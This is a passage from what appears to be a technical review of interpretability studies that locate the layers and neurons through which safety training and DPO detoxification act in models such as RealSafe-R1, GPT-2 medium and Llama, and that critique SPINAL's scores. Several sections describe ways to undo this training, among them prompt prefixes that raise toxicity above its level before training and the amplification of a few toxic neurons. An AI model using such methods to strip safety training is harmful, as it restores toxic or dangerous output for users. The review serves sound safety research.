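Another way to locate the effect is to copy some of a safety-trained model's weights into the version without that training and count how many more prompts it then refuses. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. The main pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, which have 28 layers each. RealSafe's developers made it by training the DeepSeek model on about 15,000 safety examples. The other pair is based on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

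In a test with 100 such prompts, copying all of RealSafe's MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all of its attention weights produced 8. Copying the MLP weights also produced 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts, which were chosen because RealSafe had wrongly refused them.

Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights four layers at a time. Among single blocks, layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) produced the most refusals, 13. These layers are about 30% to 40% of the way through the network, close to the relative depth of the safety layers in the Llama models. But layers 20 to 23 produced 11 refusals, and with 100 prompts a difference of two could easily be chance. When they copied both attention and MLP weights from five layers at the start, middle or end of the network, they got 8 refusals each time.

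They also searched for the best combination by adding one block at a time, starting with the most effective. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered both pairs of models and three sets of 30 prompts, but two of those results depended on a tie-break. On one prompt set, five of RealSafe's seven blocks tied with three refusals each, and in the Llama pair all eight blocks tied with none. They broke these ties by choosing the block that gave the most answers that were safe but not outright refusals.

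The blocks also interact strongly. On one set of 30 prompts, copying the eight Llama blocks separately produced 3 refusals in total, while copying them together produced 21. In RealSafe, adding the seventh and last block reduced refusals from 64 to 61 out of 100. Most of the effect therefore cannot be assigned to any single depth, even if layers 8 to 11 are the best place to start.

### Safety neurons in the first several layers

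In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached an answer that seems to conflict with the others. They use "neuron" to mean a single row or column of an attention or MLP weight matrix. They scored each neuron by how much it affects the hidden state after its layer when the model processes a request. They called a neuron a safety neuron if its score exceeded a threshold for every request in a harmful set.

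These safety neurons made up less than 1 percent of the parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77 percent of them were in attention. The researchers also tested safety neurons at different depths and found that refusals depended almost entirely on those in the first 10 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and in the first 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They conclude that the first several layers handle safety together.

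Much of the conflict with the safety layers comes from how the two studies label layers. Both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the "first several" layers, 1 to 16, include the whole "middle" block from 6 to 12. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, layers 1 to 10 include more than half of the block from 6 to 14. A test that adds layers from the bottom upward shows where the important part ends, but not where it begins.

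The remaining disagreement is about the layers below 6, where the gap was still very small. When Zhao and colleagues worked from the last layer downward, the dependence appeared only after they had included nearly all the safety neurons, so some of the earliest ones seem to matter.

One explanation is that the two methods look at different token positions. One method measures the gap only at the last token, but neurons act at every token. To understand "kill a Python process", a model has to connect "kill" with "process" at the request's tokens before the result can reach the last token. If early attention makes this connection, refusals depend on it even before a gap appears at the last token. This would also fit the large share of safety neurons in attention.

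Zhao and colleagues selected safety neurons using only harmful requests, so some of these neurons may be needed for reading any text. But scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics depended very little on them. This suggests that they are more specific to safety than the selection rule guarantees, although refusals could also be more sensitive than those tests to general disruption of the model.

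Li, Su and colleagues measured this overlap by finding safety neurons separately with ten sets of harmful requests. They divided the number of neurons common to all ten results by the number that appeared in at least one. This ratio was between 0.48 and 0.62 in four models. After they removed neurons that were also important for ordinary requests, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19.

With ten sets, the ratio can exaggerate how much the results differ. If the sets are equally large, a ratio of 0.48 means that between 48 and 90 percent of each set's neurons appear in all ten, reaching 90 percent if the remaining neurons are different in every set. For a ratio of 0.14, the range is 14 to 62 percent. The choice of harmful requests therefore substantially affects which neurons are identified as specific to safety. The depth of these neurons may be more stable, because two sets with no neurons in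 common could still lie in the same layers.

The studies may also disagree about attention and MLPs because they measured different things. Zhao and colleagues measured which parts a finished model relies on to refuse, while Zong and colleagues measured which changed weights transfer refusal to another model. Attention in the untuned model may already gather the information needed to recognise a harmful request. Safety training could then leave attention mostly unchanged and alter how the MLPs respond, and refusals would still depend on both.

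Zhao and colleagues also trained only the safety neurons of three base models on 50 examples of refusals. In Llama-2-7B, the average success rate of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, fell from 98.8 to 5.3 percent. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusal by training only MLP matrices, so a model can probably learn to refuse through either its attention weights or its MLP weights.

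## Training GPT-2 against toxic text: small changes in many layers

An early study of a simpler behaviour than refusal, swearing and insults, found tiny changes spread over much of the network, whereas the studies of refusal mostly look for a block of layers that matters more than the rest. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text and then traced how the training had worked. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 24 layers and about 355 million parameters, so it was already small and old at the time of the study.

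### Vectors that promote toxic words

An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons. Each neuron i has a key vector k and a value vector v:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP. The function σ is GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values slightly below zero. The key vector therefore determines when a neuron is active, and the value vector determines what it adds to the stream. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 98,304 in total.

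To find toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. The probe used the last layer's hidden states, averaged over tokens, and was 94 percent accurate. They then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction and multiplied each by the unembedding to see which words it promotes. The most similar vector, from neuron 770 in layer 19 (counting from 0), promotes obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

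As a check, they subtracted some of these directions from the last hidden state while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to draw out toxic text. The unmodified model's average toxicity, scored by Perspective API, was 0.453. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245. This confirms that the directions represent toxic words. It is weak evidence that these neurons cause the toxicity, because subtracting a swear-word direction just before the unembedding lowers the scores of swear words whatever produced them.

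### Building the preference pairs

Lee and colleagues built DPO's training pairs by using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and GPT-2's own most likely continuation as the preferred text. They generated the rejected text with PPLM, a technique that pushes a model's activations toward a chosen attribute while it writes, in this case toxicity as measured by their probe. They made 24,576 pairs, but training stopped improving after about 6,700.

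The preferred text was already what GPT-2 would have written, so the model had to learn little beyond avoiding toxic words. The study also used the same probe to guide the toxic examples and to select the toxic neurons, so it may overstate how much of GPT-2's toxicity lies along the probe's direction.

DPO lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

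### A distributed offset

Training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Yet the toxic neurons became much less active. A neuron's activation depends only on its key k and its input x, and k was nearly the same, so x must have changed.

Lee and colleagues therefore measured the base-tuned difference just before the MLP of layer 19. Across prompts, DPO had shifted the residual stream in a consistent direction, away from states that activate neuron 770. They call this shift an offset. For example, if k · x was 2 in the original model and the offset lowers it to 0.2, the activation falls from 1.95 to 0.12.

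They then looked for the source of the offset in the value vectors of earlier layers. To their surprise, most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction, especially in the layers just below layer 19. Most neurons are inactive on any given token, and GeLU gives them a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of their value vectors' contribution. A value vector that moves against the offset therefore adds to it.

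Small changes to many value vectors can add up to a large offset. As a made-up example, suppose that every value vector moves by 0.001 against the offset and that every neuron has an activation of −0.1. Each neuron then contributes 0.0001 to the offset, and the 77,824 neurons below layer 19 together contribute 7.8. Real contributions vary and partly cancel.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because DPO penalises departures from the starting model. The training settings probably contributed too. Training on 6,700 pairs, four per step, takes about 1,700 steps. Each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which was one millionth, so few weights can have moved by more than about 0.002.

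The three meanings of "where" refer to different places here, much as they did in the toy network. DPO changed weights slightly in every layer. The hidden states differ by an offset that builds up over many layers. One of its clearest effects is the drop in activation at neuron 770, which comes almost entirely from the neuron's changed input. Interventions can identify the toxic neurons themselves, although training barely changed their weights. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by 10, the DPO model's toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the original level, and its perplexity stayed the same.

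In the formula above, this last step only amplifies activations that DPO had left above zero, because multiplying k by 10 does not change the sign of k · x. GPT-2's bias terms, which the formula omits, could make some difference. They instead describe the step as enlarging the regions of hidden states that activate the neurons. The amplified neurons may also be more active than they ever were in the original model. The experiment shows that these neurons can still produce toxic text, which helps explain why such training is easy to undo, but it does not show that DPO reduced toxicity by making them less active.

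The published version adds Llama-2-7b, where DPO lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. The weights again barely changed, but earlier value vectors did not show the same pattern of shifts. In this model a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which acts as a gate, and both fell for the toxic neurons. Reopening eight gates raised toxicity to 0.217, undoing 36 percent of the reduction, and tripling the other factor raised it to 0.244, undoing 48 percent. In GPT-2, intervening on the activations had undone all of the reduction. Lee and colleagues did not establish which weight changes had closed the gates.

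### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* Andrew Lee, who led the original study, is a co-author. In each original model, the researchers set the toxic neurons, defined as the 256 most similar to a toxicity probe, to their average activations after DPO and left everything else unchanged. The toxicity scores come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with those above.

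| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of reduction explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

So the mechanism Lee and colleagues emphasised accounts for about a quarter of the reduction in toxicity in their own model and for much less in newer ones. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Projecting Out the Malice* by switching off toxic neurons. Switching off the top 500 lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They point out that the remaining neurons can still combine to produce toxic words, partly because a value vector that normally suppresses such words promotes them when its activation is negative.

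These results are evidence against the toxic neurons being the main route to less toxic text, but they don't rule out the offset. The residual stream carries the offset to the unembedding, where it could lower the scores of toxic words without passing through any toxic neuron.

Yang and colleagues propose that the rest of the effect comes from neurons throughout the network. They measured how much DPO changed each neuron's contribution along the toxic direction. The contribution decreased for 52 to 58 percent of neurons and increased for the others. They sorted the neurons with decreased contributions into four groups, according to whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation is positive or negative. Patching all four groups reproduced 85 percent of DPO's toxicity reduction in Llama and 94 percent in Gemma, and exceeded DPO's reduction in the other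 two models.

This success is less impressive because Yang and colleagues chose the neurons whose changes had helped. Patching the unhelpful neurons instead raised GPT-2's toxicity from 0.545 to 0.853. Random changes in activation would also split the neurons into a helpful and an unhelpful half, and the helpful half into four groups of similar size. In Llama, each group contains 24 to 26 percent of the helpful neurons. They also found almost no correlation between a neuron's similarity to the probe and its change in activation, and they call the changes "largely random". DPO probably differs from noise in that the helpful changes slightly outweigh the unhelpful ones, with both adding up to large totals.

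Another of their experiments avoids the selection problem by using no information from the DPO model. They changed the activations of 55 percent of neurons by 1 percent each, in the direction that the probe indicated should reduce toxicity. This lowered toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2 and 0.241 in Llama, about the same as DPO, with some loss in text quality. Many tiny changes are therefore enough to reduce toxicity this much, although DPO may not make the same ones.

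### Trying to remove the offset

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) repeated DPO on Lee and colleagues' pairs to compare it with their new method. In a sample text, DPO changed the hidden states slightly across many tokens and layers, though its weight changes tended to be larger in later layers. Key and value vectors again barely changed. Activations changed most in the neurons that point most strongly toward or away from toxicity, so the sizes of the changes are not random. A linear correlation like the one Yang and colleagues calculated can miss this pattern.

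One of their attacks is also a rough test of the offset. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the DPO model's and the original model's hidden states on toxic text, then removed that direction from the DPO model's states as it ran.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Average difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.315 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.248 |

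This undid about 31 percent of the reduction in GPT-2 medium and 2 percent in Gemma. If DPO only added one fixed vector at each layer, removing that vector should have restored more of the toxicity. But the test is imprecise, because removing a direction also deletes whatever the original model had stored along it. In a separate attack, Sepahvand and colleagues searched for prompt prefixes that would make the DPO model's hidden states resemble the original's. These prefixes raised GPT-2 medium's toxicity to 0.660, above its level before training, so DPO had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

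An attempt to unlearn toxicity also suggests that it has no single location. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that pushing hidden states on unwanted text toward a fixed vector worked poorly on toxicity. The paper attributes this to toxicity being distributed across layers, and instead uses an objective that covers several layers at once.

### A GPT-2 trained to write negative reviews

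Researchers can also set the depth of a change in advance by choosing which layers to train. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this in a published exploration of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. It started with a model that had already learned to write film reviews, then used reinforcement learning to reward reviews that a classifier judged negative.

The analysis uses the prompt "This movie was really". The starting model scored "bad" 0.09 below "good", while the trained model scored it 2.02 above, so "bad" went from 0.9 times as likely as "good" to 7.5 times as likely.

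Through the logit lens, the two models were identical up to layer 10 (again counting from 0) and diverged only in the last two layers. They could not have diverged earlier, because the training library had frozen all the other layers by default. The MLP in layer 10 contributed most to the preference for "bad".

EleutherAI then patched hidden states from the trained model into the starting one. The preference for "bad" appeared only when the patch replaced the state at the last word, "really", as it entered layer 11. This too follows largely from the design, because the states entering layers 0 to 10 are the same in both models, and the model predicts the next word from the state at the last one.

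Patching just two attention heads in layer 10 was enough to make the starting model prefer "bad". But the starting model gave the two words almost equal probability, so a very small change could have reversed its preference.

The post presents these results as a beginning. It covers one prompt, uses the gap between "bad" and "good" to represent negativity in general, and reports that the patches did not fully recover the model's performance. It recommends testing other prompts and longer texts, and finding out what the heads do. The experiment shows that training two late layers can be enough to change the tone of a model's predictions, but it cannot show where the change would have occurred if all 12 layers had been trained.

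### From GPT-2 to current models

Repeating the training and testing every neuron takes little compute in a small model, and some of what Lee and colleagues found has held up in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In all four of Yang and colleagues' models, value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals. Vectors that similar can still differ by about 14 percent of their length, so "almost unchanged" is a loose description.

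The reversal of direction through inactive neurons is less likely to carry over to newer models. In GPT-2 medium, 87 percent of neurons have a negative average activation, compared with about half in the three newer models. With a nearly even split, shifting value vectors against the offset would help at some neurons and hurt at others, which may be why the pattern was missing in Llama-2.

Avoiding swear words is also simpler than refusing dangerous requests. A model can avoid swear words by lowering their scores in almost any context, but to refuse a dangerous request it has to work out what the user wants, since the request may contain no offensive words.

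The training also differs. The toxicity experiments applied DPO directly to pretrained models, using artificial pairs that differ mainly in toxicity. Current assistants usually go through supervised fine-tuning first and then learn from much larger and more varied data, which could change their weights more and less evenly. In Olmo 3 7B, the harmfulness direction changed most during supervised fine-tuning, which none of these toxicity experiments included.

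## Preference-trained models drawn as curves through depth

In GPT-2, DPO reduced toxicity through tiny weight changes in every layer. By contrast, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPINAL* that DPO mainly reshapes the last ten or so layers, typically layers 21 to 30, and largely preserves the earlier ones.

SPINAL describes each layer with three numbers: its position in the network, an exponent for how widely its hidden states spread over different directions, and the distance between the logit lens predictions after that layer and after the next. Plotting these numbers layer by layer gives each model a curve in three dimensions. Das and colleagues report that the curves of DPO models end in a smooth stretch, where the exponent rises and the distance between predictions shrinks, while the curves of base models turn abruptly.

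### The spectral exponent

At each layer, the researchers take one hidden state per prompt from a batch of 64 prompts, subtract the average and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which these states vary most. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on, in descending order, give the amount of variation along each direction. If a few directions dominate, the values fall quickly. The body of the paper describes this fall with an exponent α:

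σₖ ≈ C · k^(−1/α)

The researchers fit a straight line to log σₖ against log k, leaving out roughly the first tenth of the values, and set α to −1/slope. They discard layers where the line fits poorly (R² below 0.97). Subtracting the average leaves at most 63 nonzero singular values from 64 prompts, so each fit uses at most 57 points.

Under this formula, a larger α means a flatter spectrum. The first four values are proportional to 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 when α = 1, and to 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50 when α = 2. But the abstract defines α as the negative slope, so a larger α means a steeper spectrum.

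Like its abstract, the paper calls a rise in α "spectral sharpening" and says that the rise lowers the effective dimension, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, which estimates how many directions carry the variation. But in the four-value example, raising α from 1 to 2 increases the effective dimension from 1.9 to 3.0. One appendix correctly notes that α grows when the values fall more slowly, but the paper never reconciles this with calling the rise sharpening.

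If Das and colleagues used the formula in the body of their paper, their results mean that DPO spread the late hidden states over more directions, but if they used the abstract's definition, DPO concentrated them in fewer. The two versions of α are reciprocals, so both would change at the same layers. The contradiction therefore creates more uncertainty about how DPO changed the hidden states than about which layers it affected.

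Another limitation of the exponent is that, like CKA, it doesn't change when training adds the same vector to every hidden state. This matters for DPO in particular, because the exponent would largely miss an offset like the one Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, even if that offset caused much of the change in behaviour.

### The Fisher–Rao step between layers

For the third number, the researchers apply the logit lens after two adjacent layers, which gives two distributions p and q over the vocabulary. The Fisher–Rao distance between them is

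step = 2 · arccos( Σ √(p(v) · q(v)) )

where the sum runs over all words v. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, so the sum is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. The step is 0 for identical distributions and π for distributions with no words in common.

Suppose the only possible words are "Sure" and "Sorry", and the readout moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). The sum is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894, and the step is twice its arccosine, 2 × 0.464, or about 0.93. The same change in probability gives a larger step near certainty. Raising "Sure" from 0.50 to 0.59 is a step of 0.18, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 is a step of 0.44.

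Das and colleagues measure the steps at the last token of each of 512 prompts, average them, and divide by π. They interpret short steps in the late layers as a sign that the prediction has settled. They prefer this distance to the distance between hidden states because rescaling the states can shrink the distance between them without changing anything important.

Their own formula brings that problem back because, like Tan and colleagues' formula, it omits the final normalisation, which *TRACE* (2026) describes as part of the standard logit lens. For example, a move from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1) is a step of 0.28, but if both hidden states became four times as long without changing direction, the step would shrink to 0.10. Training that only lengthened the late hidden states could therefore make the prediction look settled. The paper acknowledges that rescaled scores can shorten the steps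 and proposes a test for this, but does not report one.

To save computation, the main procedure compares only the 2,048 words most likely after the earlier layer. It therefore ignores words outside this list that become likely at the later layer, and may underestimate the largest jumps. An appendix describes a version that avoids this problem by combining the most likely words from both layers. All of these steps also depend on the logit lens, which is often unreliable at intermediate layers.

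### Five models and their scores

SPINAL combines three measurements, all taken from the last ten layers, into one score. The first is the alignment difference:

Δ = Σ [(α_tuned − α_base) − (s_tuned − s_base)]

Here s is the step divided by π. Δ is large if training raised the exponent and shortened the steps. The second measurement is coherence, 1/(1 + C), where C is the average distance between neighbouring layers when α and s are plotted against each other. A smoother path gives a smaller C. The third, G, is the last ten layers' share of the squared size of the gradients during DPO. Gradients are the slopes that tell training how to adjust each weight. The score is

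score = 0.4 · Δ + 0.2 · coherence + 0.3 · G

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published components.

| Aligned model | Δ | C | G | Published score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.184 | 0.137 | 0.642 | 0.779 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.152 | 0.128 | 0.613 | 0.731 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 | 0.134 | 0.122 | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.40 |
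| Qwen | 0.119 | 0.153 | 0.562 | 0.665 | 0.39 |

None of the published scores matches the formula. With a Δ of 0.184, Phi-2 could score at most 0.57, even with coherence and G at their maximum of 1. The discussion section gives a second formula that subtracts a penalty for uneven curves, which can only lower the result. An appendix gives a third, with equal weights and each component rescaled against the other models in the comparison.

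Das and colleagues defend their weights by reporting that at least 90 percent of random alternatives leave the ranking of the models unchanged. The recalculated scores keep the published order, so the error may not affect the ranking, but it makes the size of any gap between two models hard to interpret.

The paper also gives the five base models scores of 0.40 to 0.46, but the formula allows a base model at most 0.2, because its Δ from itself is zero and it has no DPO gradients.

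It is also unclear which checkpoints the scores describe. The appendix lists pairs from the Llama 3, Phi-2, Gemma and Mistral families, but none from DeepSeek or Qwen. It labels the aligned versions instruction-tuned, so the comparisons may capture the effects of supervised fine-tuning and other training besides DPO. Das and colleagues acknowledge that SPINAL measures the net effect of everything that happened between the two checkpoints, and recommend more closely matched pairs.

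The layer numbers are also a problem, because layers 21 to 30 are the last ten only in a 30-layer network. Llama-3-8B, one of the listed models, has 32 layers, so this range leaves out its final two. Gemma-2B, also listed, has only 18 layers, so it has none in this range.

### Whether the last ten layers differ from the rest

A sum over the last ten layers cannot show that the other layers changed less, because Δ would be just as large if DPO had raised α by the same amount in every layer. The paper acknowledges that this choice of layers "enforces a localization hypothesis". It argues that preference training should act most strongly in the last layers because they influence the output most directly. This is a reasonable assumption, but summing over only those layers doesn't test it.

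The robustness checks do not fill this gap. One varies how many of the final layers are included, from 6 to 14. The paper leaves sliding a fixed-width window through the whole network, to see where the effect peaks, to future work. Another check changes which token positions are measured, and the difference between aligned and base scores falls only from 0.41 to between 0.37 and 0.40. But the published scores for the paper's five models give differences of 0.23 to 0.36, so this stability result seems to come from a different calculation.

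G is the only one of the three components that compares the last ten layers with the rest. An even spread over 30 layers would give them a share of 0.33, so shares of 0.56 to 0.64 suggest a concentration, although squaring exaggerates it. If gradients were the same size within each group of layers, those in the last ten would need to be only about 1.9 times as large as the others to give Phi-2's share of 0.64. Late layers may also receive larger gradients in other kinds of fine-tuning. Calculating G requires the logs from the DPO run, which outside researchers normally lack for released models.

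A comparison of the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B provides better evidence because it plots α at every layer. The largest changes are in the late layers, although the instruct model's values are also shifted across the whole network. This supports the view that alignment training acts mainly in late layers, but only for one model and one quantity whose meaning is uncertain.

The appendix describes a more direct test, which is to calculate CKA between the base and aligned models at every layer and see whether they differ only near the end. It includes plots for Qwen2-1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B pairs, but no conclusions from them.

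### Removing the late signature

Das and colleagues also compared the aligned Phi-2 with three altered versions. The base model's published score was 0.421.

| Version of Phi-2 | Δ | Sum of steps, last ten layers | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.184 | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Layers 21 to 30 randomised | 0.051 | 0.406 | 0.312 |
| Reward modelling without DPO | 0.063 | 0.372 | 0.408 |
| Fine-tuning spread evenly over all layers | 0.077 | 0.343 | 0.453 |

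SPINAL treats the first alteration as the most diagnostic, because the path becomes irregular even though the earlier layers are intact. But randomising ten layers would damage any model, aligned or not, and SPINAL measures exactly those layers. A more informative control would randomise ten early or middle layers instead, or the same ten layers in the base model. The appendix proposes comparing damage to late and early layers but leaves the results blank, as it does for two other controls, shuffled inputs and a model tuned only on harmless tasks.

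The last row of the table shows that spreading the updates evenly weakened the signature, which suggests that SPINAL responds to how training distributes its changes. The table does not include data on how this version behaved. If it refused harmful requests as well as the DPO model did, a strong late signature would not be necessary for alignment.

The step sizes are also puzzling. The aligned model's steps sum to 0.221, or about 0.02 per layer on average. Yet the appendix plots the steps of a representative pair on a scale from 0.30 to 0.55, and ten steps of that size would add up to 3 or more.

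Das and colleagues do not claim that the late layers cause aligned behaviour, and they say that SPINAL cannot separate where alignment is learned from where it is expressed. As a causal test, they suggest copying the hidden states of the last ten layers from the aligned model into the base model. This test would not separate the two either. If both models have the same final normalisation and unembedding, copying just the last hidden state reproduces the aligned model's next-token prediction, wherever in the network training acted.

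### The score and the models' behaviour

The researchers measured how often the five base and five aligned models complied with harmful requests, how well they refused, and how helpful they were on harmless tasks. Across all ten models, the SPINAL score had a rank correlation of −0.85 with harmful compliance, 0.89 with refusal quality, and close to zero with helpfulness.

These figures mostly reflect that every aligned model scored higher than every base model. Among the five base models alone, the first two correlations shrink to −0.1 and 0.1. Among the five aligned models, a higher score always goes with fewer harmful answers and better refusals. It also always goes with lower helpfulness, which falls from 0.88 for Qwen to 0.72 for Phi-2, although the overall correlation is near zero. With five models from different families, there is no way to tell whether the late layers or some other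 difference between the families explains this order. Das and colleagues treat the behavioural results as secondary and advise against using the score as a pass-or-fail safety test.

### Keeping the direction of each update

The length of a Fisher–Rao step shows how far a readout moves but not in which direction. The steps from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) and to (0.1, 0.9) both have length 0.93, although the first favours "Sure" and the second "Sorry". A readout that takes the second step and then reverses it has also taken two steps of 0.93, but it ends where it started.

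Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, keep this information. Their method, Logit-Trajectory, treats the change in the vocabulary scores z between adjacent layers as a vector:

Δz(l) = z(l+1) − z(l)

In the two-word example, subtracting the average change gives updates of (1.1, −1.1) and (−1.1, 1.1). Their cosine similarity is −1, so they count as opposites under this measure.

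Jung and Jung combine the updates from a whole dataset into one pattern through depth and describe it with measures such as coherence and angular rotation. Broadly, coherence is high when updates point the same way, and rotation is large when their direction turns from layer to layer. SPINAL instead uses "coherence" to mean the smoothness of a path in α and step length. Such a path can be smooth while the favoured words keep changing.

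The study covers six languages and five language-processing tasks. Its summaries showed consistent patterns across layers that divergence-based and similarity-based methods often blurred, because those methods reduce each step to a single number.

The case study applies the method to safety classification, where no single rule defines the categories. Jung and Jung evaluated how clearly the plotted trajectories separated and how well they worked for classification. As with probes, accurate classification could depend partly on topic or writing style. Linking that accuracy to alignment training would also require the same trajectories from the base model.

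Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it turns the two updates above into (6.1, 3.9) and (3.9, 6.1), whose cosine similarity is 0.91 instead of −1. Comparing directions in score space therefore requires first subtracting the average change from each update. An update vector also gives equal weight to every word in the vocabulary, including thousands that the model would almost never produce. The Fisher–Rao distance gives such words little weight, so it is better for measuring how much a prediction changed, but it does not give the direction of the change.

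### What a path adds to distances at each layer

The base-tuned difference measures the gap between two models at one layer, while a trajectory summary describes how a single model moves from layer to layer. Trajectory summaries can therefore compare models whose hidden states have different lengths and so cannot be subtracted.

Curves through depth can also show the layer at which a change happens. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tracks the similarity between a hidden state and a harm direction, and reduces the path to seven numbers: the final value, the average, the total rise, the curvature, the share of steps that go up, the layer where the similarity first passes a threshold, and the similarity at that layer. Two prompts could end with the same similarity even if one passed the threshold at layer 8 and the other at layer 28. A simple linear classifier given only these seven numbers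 came within one point of a neural network on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. *N-GLARE* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole models, judging their safety from the angles and probabilities along internal trajectories without generating any text.

A researcher who keeps only the distances between neighbouring points on a path loses its shape. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, compare pretraining checkpoints by their log-probabilities on texts and find that models follow a spiral during pretraining. A straight line could have the same distances between successive checkpoints.

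Trajectory summaries can in turn miss changes that appear in the difference between the base and tuned models' hidden states. Suppose training added a fixed vector to the residual stream at layer 1 and left all later updates unchanged. The hidden states would differ at every layer from layer 1 on, but every step after the first would be the same in both models.

Longer steps also do not identify the layers that training changed. In the toy network, step length changes most at layer 3, whose weights are the same in both models.

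## Why the last layers change most in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning changes the last layers most, and so does further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. The change in the last layers that SPINAL treats as a mark of preference training may therefore be due more to fine-tuning in general than to alignment.

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2, an open model family with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these because most developers release only models trained with both SFT and preference training.

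### OLMo 2 before and after SFT

The researchers ran both versions of each model on up to 1,000 inputs from each of seven datasets, which include general knowledge questions (MMLU), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), programming tasks and encyclopedia text. They averaged each input's hidden states over its tokens and compared these averages at every layer.

In the 64-layer OLMo2-32B, CKA between the base and SFT models stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. CKA doesn't change if training adds the same vector to every state, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance between the two models' average states. This distance stayed below 1 through most of the network and rose above 12 in the last five layers.

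The rise from 1 to 12 probably overstates the change. The hidden states of both models grow much longer in the last fifth of the network, so the difference between them would grow even if it stayed the same fraction of their length. But cosine similarity, which ignores length, also fell near the end, so longer states don't fully explain the rise. The CKA plateau probably understates the change, because CKA tends to be high with 1,000 inputs and several thousand dimensions.

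Averaging over tokens also hides where in the text the two models differ. Laubrock trained linear probes on base models and tested them on the final post-trained models, and vice versa. The probes lost little accuracy on text tokens. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, they lost more accuracy in deeper layers in all models and tasks, although probes trained and tested on the same model could still decode the information there. A long input has many text positions and only one answer position, so an average over tokens mostly reflects the positions that change least.

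Studies commonly find that fine-tuning changes the last layers most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest changes came in roughly the last 10% of layers in every model and task studied.

Weight updates also grew with depth. In OLMo2-13B, the change in each layer's attention matrices was about 0.05 in the early layers, began to climb after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. However, Zhao and colleagues measured this in a separate fine-tuning run on another dataset, and left out the MLPs. They also report absolute change, so a layer with larger weights could show a larger change even if its weights changed by the same proportion. Across layers, weight change had a correlation of −0.79 with the cosine similarity between the two models' states, but any two quantities that change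 steadily with depth will be strongly correlated.

The comparison may also not isolate SFT. An appendix to the paper describes OLMo-2-Instruct as a pure SFT model, but the released Instruct models also went through DPO and reinforcement learning. If the researchers used those instead of the separate SFT checkpoints, their results include the effects of preference training.

### Training only a middle block

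Zhao and colleagues tested whether the last layers, which change most in fine-tuning, are also the best place to put a small update. They divided each OLMo 2 model into fifths, applied LoRA to only some of the fifths while keeping the total number of trainable parameters nearly constant, and measured accuracy on GSM8K.

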